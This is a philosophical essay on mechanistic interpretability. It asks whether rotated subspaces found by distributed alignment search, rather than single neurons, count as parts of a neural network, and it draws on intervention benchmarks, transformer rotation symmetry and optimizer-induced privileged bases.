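Philosophers who write about artificial networks accept a wide range of components. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, count as a component "any unit or structure that serves to achieve a specific function", and mention circuits, distributed representations and subspaces. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), lists activation patterns alongside neurons, layers and circuits. Williams and colleagues allow that a representation may be carried by a single neuron or by a direction in activation space that doesn't line up with any neuron.

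Kästner and Crook come closest to defending this breadth when they answer the objection that networks cannot be decomposed into components with different functions. They reply that components need not coincide with neurons or layers, that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that only research can show how decomposable a given network is. They do not specify exact criteria that a system must meet. Their main evidence is a curve-detecting circuit that Chris Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. Olah and colleagues tested its curve-detecting neurons on natural and synthetic images and found that the neurons responded to curves regardless of fill or colour. They then set the weights of another network by hand to follow the algorithm they had inferred, and this network responded to the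 same images in a very similar way.

Several methods gave the same result, and the researchers could rebuild what the circuit does, which is strong evidence that it is a component. But the circuit consists of particular neurons and connections that one could mark on a wiring diagram, so we learn little from it about patterns that have no neurons of their own.

Rabiza discusses a more relevant case. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the layer's activity in terms of a large dictionary of features. They obtained more than 4,000 features, each a weighted combination of many neurons' activities. A human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, and activating particular features changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways. The researchers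 could also get coarser or finer features by choosing a smaller or larger dictionary. Rabiza sees this as an advantage, because different audiences need different levels of detail. But it also brings back the carving problem, because it does not settle which dictionary, if any, contains the network's parts.

Rabiza's main philosophical argument is about whether a network can be a mechanism at all if its designers specify it only mathematically. Following Piccinini, Rabiza holds that the entities in a computing mechanism are medium-independent. They may be voltages, magnetic states or positions of mechanical parts, as long as the medium has enough degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying. Two light switches, for example, have enough to record two yes-or-no answers, but one switch does not. The position of the left switch could record one answer, and whether the switches match could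 record the other. The argument shows that a network's parts need no particular physical location, but it does not show that a pattern of activity is one of those parts.

Listing activation patterns beside neurons also hides the fact that they are different kinds of thing. Kaiser divides components into entities, which are objects that persist through time, and activities, which entities carry out over time. A neuron is an entity, but an activation pattern is something that neurons do together, so it fits better among the activities. Kaiser allows an activity to involve many entities, so someone could count patterns as components while accepting that neurons are the only entities involved. However, a pattern the network has stored but is not currently producing would then not be a component, because Kaiser counts only activities that are taking place.

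In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that features are generally not neurons or weights. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could detect them. But they require the stages of an explanation to match the network's layers and be "locatable". A feature would then belong to a definite layer but not to particular neurons within it. The comparison with particles also calls for caution, because Hodgkin and Huxley's activation particles were posits too.

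These philosophers generally argue that networks are mechanisms but assume that distributed patterns can be parts of them. Williams and colleagues are the most explicit about this. They call it a working assumption that a network's fundamental components are features, and recommend that philosophers examine it.

### A checklist for parts

The criteria and objections can be combined into six conditions that a genuine part might have to meet:

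1. It has a location, whether in physical space, in a set of neurons or in a subspace.
2. It has a cluster of properties that stay the same over a specified range of conditions.
3. Researchers can detect it by methods that do not share the same assumptions.
4. Researchers can change it while holding the other parts fixed. This is stricter than Craver's criterion, which requires only that changing the part changes something else.
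5. It performs an operation of its own that contributes to the phenomenon under the conditions in which the phenomenon normally occurs.
6. It is not gerrymandered, meaning that there is a principled reason to prefer it to other ways of dividing the system.

Only the location condition can entail a spatial boundary, and only if "location" means a region of physical space, as it does in some accounts. *The requirements of mechanistic explanation*, for instance, calls for the system's "relevant spatial sub-parts".

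Something can meet the other five conditions without having a spatial boundary. Telephone engineers used to send many calls along the same wire by shifting each call to its own band of frequencies, so no spatial boundary separated the calls. Each band still had stable properties and carried its own conversation. Engineers could detect each band with different instruments and filter out one call without disturbing the others. The division into bands was not arbitrary, because the equipment at both ends separated the calls at those frequencies. By contrast, a quarter of a neuron is an arbitrary piece even though it has a definite spatial boundary.

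## How distributed alignment search matches a variable to a rotated subspace

Nobody chooses the directions in which a trained network encodes information, so researchers have to look for them. In distributed alignment search (DAS), a researcher proposes a simple algorithm that might describe what the network computes, and a computer searches a layer's activity for subspaces that play the roles of the algorithm's variables. To test a subspace, the researcher replaces the activity in it and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

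### Swapping activity between inputs

Researchers could instead train a small program, called a probe, to read a variable from the layer's activity, but a variable can be readable without affecting the output. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, imagine someone throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents it. Researchers have to intervene on a network's activity to learn which information it uses.

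The simplest intervention is ablation, which switches neurons off, much as a lesion disables part of a brain. Ablation reveals little about a distributed representation, because switching a neuron off disturbs every representation it takes part in.

An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, is more selective. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher gives a language model the prompt "The capital of France is", gets the answer "Paris", and records the model's internal activity. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", but partway through sets one component to the value it had for France. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", the component carries information that affects the answer. The Germany prompt is the base input, and the France prompt, which supplies the replacement value, is the source input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues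 (2025) mention in *MIB* that the technique has the advantage of giving the component only values that some real input produces, whereas adding noise or switching neurons off can push it outside its normal range.

Researchers can make the same swap in an algorithm and work out the result in advance. For the 20-degree network from the first section, an obvious algorithm stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then checks whether both are 1. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). If the first variable takes its value from the source, it becomes 1. The second variable is still 1 from the base, so the algorithm's answer changes from "false" to "true".

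If neuron 1 carries the first variable, swapping neuron 1 should have the same effect on the network. The swap raises neuron 1 from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves neuron 2 at 0.94. Their sum minus 1.8 is −0.26, so the network still outputs "false". The swap also puts the layer into a state that none of the four inputs produces, although each neuron's value is normal on its own.

There are 16 ways to choose a base and a source from the four inputs, and this is the only one in which swapping neuron 1 gives the wrong answer. Researchers call the share of correct outcomes the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which here is 15/16, or about 94 percent. This score makes the neuron look better than it is, because the swap should leave the answer unchanged in 12 of the 16 cases, so swapping nothing would score 75 percent. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a useless intervention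 would score on the same inputs.

### Rotating before the swap

A distributed interchange intervention adds a step before the swap, in which the researcher rotates the base and source activity onto new axes. The researcher then replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's and reverses the rotation. The network continues its computation from the altered activity.

The coordinates on the 20-degree network's rotated axes equal the two inputs, so replacing the first coordinate changes the base's coordinates from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Rotating back gives activities of 0.60 and 1.28, and the network now outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts.

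| State of the layer | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum minus 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with neuron 1 swapped | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base with turned axis 1 swapped | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Swapping the coordinate raises neuron 1 by 0.94 and neuron 2 by 0.34. Swapping neuron 1 alone leaves out the 0.34 increase in neuron 2, which accounts for the whole difference between −0.26 and 0.08.

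Geiger and colleagues define the operation for any number of sources. Let *h*<sub>b</sub> be the layer's activation vector for the base, and let *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>k</sub> be its activation vectors for *k* sources. The new activation vector is

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *R*<sup>−1</sup>[Proj<sub>0</sub>(*Rh*<sub>b</sub>) + Proj<sub>1</sub>(*Rh*<sub>1</sub>) + … + Proj<sub>k</sub>(*Rh*<sub>k</sub>)].

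Here *R* is the rotation and *R*<sup>−1</sup> undoes it. The rotated space consists of perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable and one for everything left over. Each Proj keeps the coordinates in one subspace and sets the others to zero, so the formula takes the value of each variable from its own source and the remainder from the base.

With a single source, the formula reduces to *h*<sub>new</sub> = *h*<sub>b</sub> + *P*(*h*<sub>s</sub> − *h*<sub>b</sub>), where *h*<sub>s</sub> is the source's activation vector and *P* keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace. In the example, the difference is (0.94, 0.34), which lies entirely along turned axis 1, so the swap adds all of it. Because *P* depends only on the subspace, the experiment tests the subspace rather than a particular set of axes. If the subspace is a plane, for example, turning its two axes within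 the plane changes neither *P* nor the result.

The fourth condition on the checklist for parts was that researchers can change one part while holding the others fixed. This swap changes both neurons but only one coordinate on the rotated axes, so it meets the condition only if the coordinates count as the parts. The experiment shows that a researcher can control the coordinates separately, but a mechanist who already thinks only neurons can be parts will describe the swap as a coordinated change to two parts.

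### Learning the rotation

The right rotation is easy to find in the 20-degree network because the weights rotate the inputs, and one only has to undo that rotation. In a network with hundreds of neurons per layer, nobody can read the rotation from the weights, so DAS learns it from examples.

The researcher trains the network and freezes its weights so that the search cannot change the network it is meant to describe. The researcher then chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions for each variable. A computer draws many combinations of base and source inputs and works out the algorithm's answer after each swap. It starts from an arbitrary rotation, performs the corresponding distributed swaps on the network, and compares the network's answers with the algorithm's. It then uses gradient descent, adjusting the rotation slightly many times to bring the answers closer.

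The quantity that the computer reduces is

Σ Loss(network's output after the distributed swap, algorithm's output after the swap),

where the sum runs over combinations of base and sources. For the loss, Geiger and colleagues use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The computer adjusts only *R*, which must remain a rotation throughout.

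After the search, the researcher measures IIA, the fraction of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. For an algorithm with *k* sources, this fraction covers every choice of one base and *k* sources, but in practice researchers estimate it from a sample.

Before DAS, researchers tested one group of neurons at a time, but the number of possible groups quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of neurons grows. Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing every way to choose 16 of 32 neurons would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years, while DAS took 502 seconds. However, gradient descent can settle on a rotation that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so a search may fail even when the subspace exists. Geiger and colleagues therefore ran each search three times from different starting points and reported the best result.

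### Abstraction with and without translation

Perfect agreement under every swap would mean that the algorithm is an exact, simplified description of the network's causal structure. Researchers call this relation causal abstraction. Its stricter and looser forms differ in the kind of location they give a variable.

Constructive abstraction, the stricter form, divides the network's neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each of the algorithm's variables and possibly one to ignore. For each variable, a rule turns its group's activity into a value of the variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if intervening on a group and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm. In symbols, τ(Run(*L*<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(i)</sub>), where *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is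 an intervention on the network, ω(*i*) is its counterpart in the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example in which two hidden neurons together represent whether two inputs match. One neuron computes the first input minus the second, the other computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. Both neurons are zero if the inputs match, and exactly one is positive if they don't. Neither neuron is enough to represent the variable alone, and neither is used for any other variable.

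The 20-degree network has no such grouping. It has two neurons and two variables, and swaps fail under either assignment of neurons to variables. But one can first re-describe the layer with an alignment map, an invertible function that gives every state of the layer new coordinates. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls this a bijective translation. If the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the re-described network, it is an abstraction of the original network under translation. Here, a 20-degree rotation is enough. DAS in its basic form uses only rotations. Other alignment maps are possible, but allowing more complicated ones creates problems of its own.

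Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand so that it compares two pairs of objects, with four neurons in one layer for the left pair and four for the right. They tested every swap in code, including 531,441 combinations of one base and two sources, and the network and the algorithm always agreed. This is constructive abstraction, with each variable located in a set of neurons. When researchers trained a network on the same kind of task instead of setting its weights by hand, they could match the variables only to subspaces.

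### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues included this trained network in the 2023 paper that introduced DAS. Psychologists have long used the network's task to test reasoning about relations. The network receives two pairs of objects and should answer "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. AABB and ABCD are true, and ABCC is false. Each object is a random list of numbers, and the network answered perfectly even for objects that had not appeared in training.

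The natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, whether the right pair matches, and whether those two results agree. In the network's first layer, Geiger and colleagues found subspaces that matched both intermediate variables with an IIA of 1.00, compared with about 0.50 for guessing. In a layer of 16 neurons, IIA rose with the size of the subspaces, from 0.88 for the smallest tested to 1.00 for the largest. No alignment in the second layer exceeded 0.67, and the third layer stayed close to chance, presumably because the network had by then merged the two comparisons into one answer.

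Neurons did much worse, with the best group in a search scoring 0.60. When Geiger and colleagues replaced each axis of the learned rotation with the closest available neuron, the score was 0.73. The search had tested only blocks of adjacent neurons, so it missed at least one better grouping. The experiment is thus strong evidence that the rotated subspaces carry the two variables, but weaker evidence that no set of neurons does.

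DAS failed to match the network to a rival algorithm. This algorithm also solves the task perfectly, but its only intermediate variable stores the identity of the first object. The match never scored above 0.52 in the first layer. This failure matters because if DAS could fit any algorithm, its successes would not be evidence of how the network works. Geiger and colleagues then searched within the subspace that DAS had found for the left pair, by fixing the first rotation and learning another inside it. They could not find the first object's identity there either. The network apparently represents whether the objects match without storing their identities in that subspace.

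Geiger and colleagues got a different result with BERT, a language model with 768 neurons in each layer's vector for a word, which they trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation. For example, people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. A simple algorithm for this task needs one variable for whether the word in the first sentence entails its replacement in the second, and another for whether there is a negation.

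DAS again found a perfect match, with an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth layer, while the best neuron-aligned match scored 0.51. But within the entailment subspace, Geiger and colleagues found smaller subspaces for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. They concluded that the apparent entailment variable was a "data structure" holding both words.

Such a structure could pass the original test. If a subspace holds "taxi" and "car", and a swap replaces them with "tree" and "oak", the relation between the words changes too. Later layers can then work out the relation from the new words, so the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts even though nothing in the subspace has compared the words. A perfect IIA therefore shows that a subspace contains enough to fix the value of a variable, but not that the network has already computed that variable. The fifth condition on the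 checklist requires a part to perform an operation of its own, and IIA alone did not distinguish storing two words from comparing them.

Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which had never learned the equality task and answered it at chance. In small networks, DAS could not raise IIA. IIA did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input, because a layer that large contains many random structures, some of which the search could exploit. Geiger and colleagues took the result as a check that DAS cannot construct new behaviour from random structure. This is reassuring for the equality experiment, which used layers of 16 and 32 neurons, but results from much larger layers call for caution, because a network may not itself use every subspace through which researchers can steer it.

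### Boundless DAS and a price-checking task

DAS requires the researcher to choose the number of dimensions for each variable, and trying every number is impractical in a large language model. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which removes this step by learning the sizes of the subspaces together with the rotation.

After the rotation, the coordinates stand in a fixed order from 1 to *d*, and each variable takes the coordinates between two boundaries, *a* and *b*. Gradient descent needs quantities that it can change gradually, so each coordinate *i* at first belongs to the variable only to a degree:

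*m*<sub>i</sub> = σ((*i* − *a*)/β) × σ((*b* − *i*)/β), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

With boundaries at 10 and 20 and β equal to 1, the degree of membership is 0.99 for coordinate 15, 0.5 for coordinate 20, and less than 0.01 for coordinate 25. A swap mixes base and source activity in these proportions. The computer lowers β during the search, which sharpens the boundaries, and rounds every degree to 0 or 1 for the final test.

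Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They instructed it to say yes only if a price fell between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. Alpaca answered correctly 85 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

- One checks whether the price is above the lower limit and leaves the rest to the final step.
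- Another checks the price against each limit separately, and answers yes if it passes both checks.
- A third finds the midpoint between the limits and measures how far the price is from it.
- The last passes on both limits as a single variable.

The two algorithms that check the price against limits reached an IIA at or above Alpaca's 85 percent accuracy on the task. The other two peaked at about 72 percent, compared with about 60 percent for a random rotation. High scores occurred only at certain layers and positions in the prompt. These results support the hypothesis that Alpaca compares the price with each limit, and they show that Boundless DAS can distinguish algorithms that give identical answers. The alignment also persisted when Wu and colleagues changed the inputs and the wording of the instructions.

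The rotation contains 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, adjustable numbers, far more than in the equality experiment. The low scores of the two rival algorithms are important evidence that the search did not succeed merely because it had so many, since it should then have fitted those algorithms as well.

### Benchmarks for neurons, subspaces and features

The early experiments compared DAS with fairly weak ways of choosing neurons. Mueller and colleagues made a stronger comparison in MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests several methods on the same tasks and models. They trained a mask to select the neurons in a layer that give the highest IIA when swapped together. They did the same for the features of sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of directions described in the previous section, and for principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a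 layer's activity varies most. As a baseline, they swapped the entire layer vector.

For a multiple-choice task, Mueller and colleagues hypothesized that a model first works out the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. Suppose the base question labels its choices A to D and the fourth is right, while the source question labels them W to Z and the second is right. Replacing the base question's position with the source's should give B, the second letter in the base question, while replacing the letter should give X. A method scores well on both variables only if it separates them.

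In another task, about cities, a method should be able to change the continent that the model gives for Paris, for example, without changing the country or the language. In addition problems, the variable is whether to carry a one. The sum 17 + 25 requires carrying and 30 + 47 does not, so replacing the carry variable in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32.

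The table gives the IIA, in percent, that Mueller and colleagues report for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Each entry lists the average over layers, then the best layer's score. The scores exclude questions that the model answered wrongly without any swap.

| Variable | DAS subspace | Selected neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | 94 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 80 / 99 | 77 / 100 |
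| Position of the answer | 77 / 91 | 66 / 73 | 58 / 65 | 46 / 68 |
| Continent of a city | 75 / 83 | 68 / 80 | 64 / 72 | 53 / 62 |
| Country of a city | 58 / 64 | 53 / 59 | 50 / 57 | 47 / 53 |
| Carrying a one | 54 / 65 | 47 / 58 | 38 / 55 | 35 / 45 |

DAS did best overall, which supports the claim that useful directions often do not line up with neurons. But selected neurons came closer to DAS than in the equality experiment. For continents, they reached 80 percent in the best layer, compared with 83 percent for DAS. In Gemma-2, a smaller model, selected neurons slightly outscored DAS in the best layer for the letter of the answer. Some variables may therefore be located fairly well in a set of neurons, once researchers search for that set properly.

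The top row shows that a high score can also be weak evidence about location. In its best layer, swapping the whole vector changes the letter every time. The letter may be the only thing in the vector that affects the output there, so the swap does not separate it from anything else. The result for the answer's position is more informative, because swapping the whole vector reaches only 68 percent, while DAS reaches 91 percent.

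Autoencoder features did no better than neurons, and on most variables did slightly worse. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped they would be the network's natural parts, but their comparison with DAS is uneven. DAS fits its directions to the variable, whereas the autoencoders' directions were fixed beforehand without any information about it, and the mask could only select among them. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference point for methods that find directions without such guidance. The same difference matters for the checklist's third condition, which requires detection by methods that do not share assumptions. An autoencoder that found the same subspace as DAS would provide independent evidence for it, but comparing IIA scores does not show whether any did.

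No method did well at finding the carry variable, and in Gemma-2 the scores were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may add numbers without one, or may encode it in a way that no rotation can isolate.

A competition later in 2025 invited researchers to improve on these scores. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), one team entered this part of it, with two methods that extend DAS with non-linear functions. For Llama-3.1, both methods raised the average for countries from 58 to 70 percent and for continents from 75 to at least 83 percent. The simpler method, the only one tested on addition, scored 53 percent on the carry variable, about the same as ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that very flexible functions can find variables that are not in the model, and call for further controls to establish whether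 a method has isolated something in the network or learned the variable on its own.

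## Whether single neurons are better candidates for parts than subspaces

A mechanist can accept every result of distributed alignment search (DAS) and still hold that the neurons are the real parts, and that a rotated subspace only summarises what several neurons do together. This position assumes that neuron axes have a special status that other axes lack. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this the privileged bases hypothesis and contrast it with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in subspaces and that a neuron's axis is only one subspace among many. Whether neurons are privileged depends on the part of the network.

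### The residual stream

Language models such as Llama are transformers, a type of network that keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. An embedding matrix supplies each token's initial list, and a series of blocks then adds to it. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, while feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. Every block applies one matrix of weights to the current list, does further computation on the result, and uses another matrix to produce a list of the original length, which it adds to the stream. After the last block, an output matrix converts the list into a score for every possible next token.

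In the experiments on Alpaca and Llama in the previous section, the "neurons" compared with subspaces were single entries of this list. Unlike an ordinary neuron, such an entry applies no function. It holds a running total of what the blocks have added to it.

### Rotating a whole model

Let *x* be the list, *W* the matrix a block uses to read it, *V* the matrix the block uses to write to it, and *f* the function the block applies in between. Ignoring normalization for now, the block changes *x* into *x* + *V f*(*Wx*).

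Now choose any rotation *R* and replace *x* with *Rx*, *W* with *WR*<sup>T</sup> and *V* with *RV*. The block reads (*WR*<sup>T</sup>)(*Rx*) = *Wx*, because *R*<sup>T</sup> undoes *R*, so *f* receives exactly the same numbers as before. The new list is

*Rx* + *RV f*(*Wx*) = *R*[*x* + *V f*(*Wx*)],

which is the old result, rotated. The next block therefore also starts from a rotated list, and the same argument applies to it. If one rotates the embeddings as well and multiplies the output matrix by *R*<sup>T</sup>, every score comes out unchanged. As *ARO* (2026) points out, the embeddings, all the blocks and the output matrix must share the same *R*.

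Normalization complicates this only slightly. Before each block, the model divides the list by its root mean square, which depends only on the list's length as a vector. Rotation preserves length, so one can rotate before or after dividing and get the same result. Models usually then multiply each entry by its own learned factor, called a gain. This step does depend on the axes, but it comes just before *W*, so one can multiply each column of *W` by the corresponding gain and delete the step. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries, and one can move this subtraction into the embeddings and the writing matrices. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove the complete result in *SliceGPT*.

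Suppose that a variable sits in entries 3 and 7 of the original model, so that swapping those entries between inputs has the effect the algorithm predicts. In the rotated model, the same swap will generally fail, because *R* has mixed these entries with the others. The subspace, however, moves with the rotation. If *P* picks it out in the original model, *RPR*<sup>T</sup> picks it out in the rotated one, and the swap gives

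*Rh*<sub>b</sub> + *RPR*<sup>T</sup>(*Rh*<sub>s</sub> − *Rh*<sub>b</sub>) = *R*[*h*<sub>b</sub> + *P*(*h*<sub>s</sub> − *h*<sub>b</sub>)].

When the subspace and the weights that read the variable are rotated together, a swap produces the original swap's result, rotated. The later blocks compute the same values from it, so the model's answer and the subspace's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stay exactly the same.

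The rotated model is a different network, so the variable does still sit in entries 3 and 7 of the original, but its location there is a poor reason to count those entries as parts. The two models pass the same signals to the same blocks in the same order, and differ only in how the signals are encoded between blocks. An explanation in terms of entries 3 and 7 would apply to only one model, even though both compute every answer in the same way. Someone who agrees with Rabiza that the entities in a computing mechanism are medium-independent has even less reason to insist on particular entries.

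### Compressing models by rotating them

Engineers use this symmetry to make language models smaller. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues first tried deleting the rows or columns of weights with the smallest norm in the model's own axes. After only a few deletions, the model's perplexity rose into the thousands, meaning it was roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among thousands of equally likely ones. They then rotated the stream at each block onto its principal components and deleted the coordinates with the least activity. Different blocks needed different rotations, so they inserted a matrix into the stream to convert from one rotation to the next.

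Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, used rotation to store models in 4-bit numbers, which allow only 16 levels. One very large entry forces the levels so far apart that the smaller entries lose most of their detail. A suitable rotation spreads the large entry out and can, for example, turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but no outlier. The table gives perplexities on a standard collection of Wikipedia text.

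| Model | Original | Rotated, 25% of coordinates deleted | Rotated, 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 5.47 | 7.24 | 6.10 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 4.88 | 6.30 | 5.40 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 3.32 | 4.60 | 3.79 |

The deletion and the rounding cause the losses, since the rotation alone changes nothing. SmoothQuant, an earlier 8-bit method that rescales entries instead of rotating them, left the smallest of these models with a perplexity of 83 when researchers applied it at 4 bits. Some models also tolerate deletion better than Llama-2. Deleting a quarter of the coordinates in the 66-billion-parameter OPT model raised its perplexity only from 9.33 to 9.68.

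Later methods choose rotations for other purposes. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for rotations that make the weight matrices easier to compress, while *La RoSA* (2025) and *TopK-Guided* (2026) rotate models to let them skip more of the small activations. *DFRot* (2024) found that rotations with no effect on a model's answers still differ in how well the model works after rounding. Refining the rotation lowered the perplexity of a 4-bit Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters by almost 1. The best axes depend on what the engineer wants to do. This removes a reason for treating the original entries as parts, but it doesn't favour any particular subspace. A principal component is convenient for compression because of how much activity varies along it, but that doesn't show that it performs an operation.

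### Where rotation changes the computation

A feed-forward block has neurons between its reading and writing matrices, and each applies a non-linear function to its own sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If two neurons have the sums *z* = (1, −1), rotating this point 45 degrees anticlockwise gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the same rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). The results differ, so one cannot rotate the sums and undo the rotation after ReLU, as one can in the residual stream.

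Rotating by *R* before ReLU always gives the same result as rotating after it only if *R* just reorders the neurons. Suppose the two results always match. When one neuron's sum is 1 and the others are 0, ReLU changes nothing, so it must also leave the rotated list unchanged. That list is a column of *R*, and the same holds for every neuron, so *R* has no negative entries. Its columns must also be perpendicular, and two columns without negative entries are perpendicular only if they never have non-zero entries in the same row. Each column therefore has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which means *R* reorders the neurons.

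These neurons therefore have a claim to being parts that residual-stream entries lack. Each neuron performs its own operation, passing on its sum if it is positive and outputting zero otherwise. This helps neurons meet the fifth condition on the checklist for parts, and also the sixth, because it gives a principled reason to divide the block into neurons rather than slanted directions.

QuaRot is a practical test of where the axes matter. Ashkboos and colleagues could rotate the residual stream by changing the weights in advance. But to rotate the activity of feed-forward neurons, they had to add a rotation after the non-linear step, which is computed every time the model runs, and then undo it in the writing matrix.

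Attention blocks fall between these cases. Each consists of several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head uses three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with other tokens' keys, and the results determine how much weight each token's value gets. The comparison multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, so rotating queries and keys together leaves it unchanged. The head then takes a weighted average of the values, which gives the same result whether the rotation comes before or after, so neither step favours single entries. However, many recent models encode a token's position by turning fixed pairs of query and key entries through an angle that depends on the position. This gives the pairs a special status, and QuaRot needed a run-time rotation there too. It also needed one to mix values across heads, because each head averages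 with its own weights. The heads are thus better candidates for parts than the entries inside them.

### Unusually large entries in trained models

If nothing in the residual stream favours its entries, a strong feature should usually contribute a little to each of them. Trained models don't always look like this. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few entries reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found the same kind of outliers in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 entries exceeded their threshold at some point.

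Elhage and colleagues measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values account for much of a list's variation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a list of entries should too if features point in random directions. The model's kurtosis was far higher, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues then ruled out causes one at a time. Removing the axis-dependent steps from normalization did not remove the outliers. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, so rounding errors gave the original axes little advantage. They also trained models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. These models performed as well as the ordinary model, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. The special axes were therefore not necessary for performance, and something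 in training had apparently produced them as a side effect.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights, was the cause. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, whichever way the axes point. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. If the first gradient for two weights is (1, 0), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 0). Rotating the problem by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (0.71, 0.71), but the step becomes proportional to (1, 1), which is 1.41 times as long.

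Caples and Neuhaus tested this suspicion in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with a form of gradient descent. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam is the cause in a small model trained on children's stories, and other work supports it. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started with two transformers that computed the same function but had differently rotated queries and keys. They would stay equivalent under gradient descent, but with Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention differed by 56 percent.

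Adam also seems to benefit from the original axes of the weights. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains a 124-million-parameter transformer less well when researchers rotate the whole weight space. This is compatible with the result of Elhage and colleagues, who rotated only the signals in the residual stream and left each weight matrix in its own coordinates.

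An entry with large outliers might meet several conditions on the checklist, since it is stable, easy to detect and open to intervention. But rotations like those in QuaRot remove outliers from the entries of a finished model without changing its answers. The direction that carried the large values is still there, though it no longer lines up with a single entry, and the same weights, suitably rotated, read from it. Adam can explain why an important direction lines up with an entry, but that doesn't make the alignment part of how the model computes.

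The weights determine which directions in the residual stream are special. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) studied a transformer with 125 million parameters and distinguished between the directions that the output matrix reads and the directions in which the middle layers mainly compute. Turning the attention values 10 degrees towards the output directions did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. The choice of axes for the middle layers hardly mattered, since the models reached the same quality in 25 training runs with 13 different rotations inserted midway.

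### Shared axes in brains and image networks

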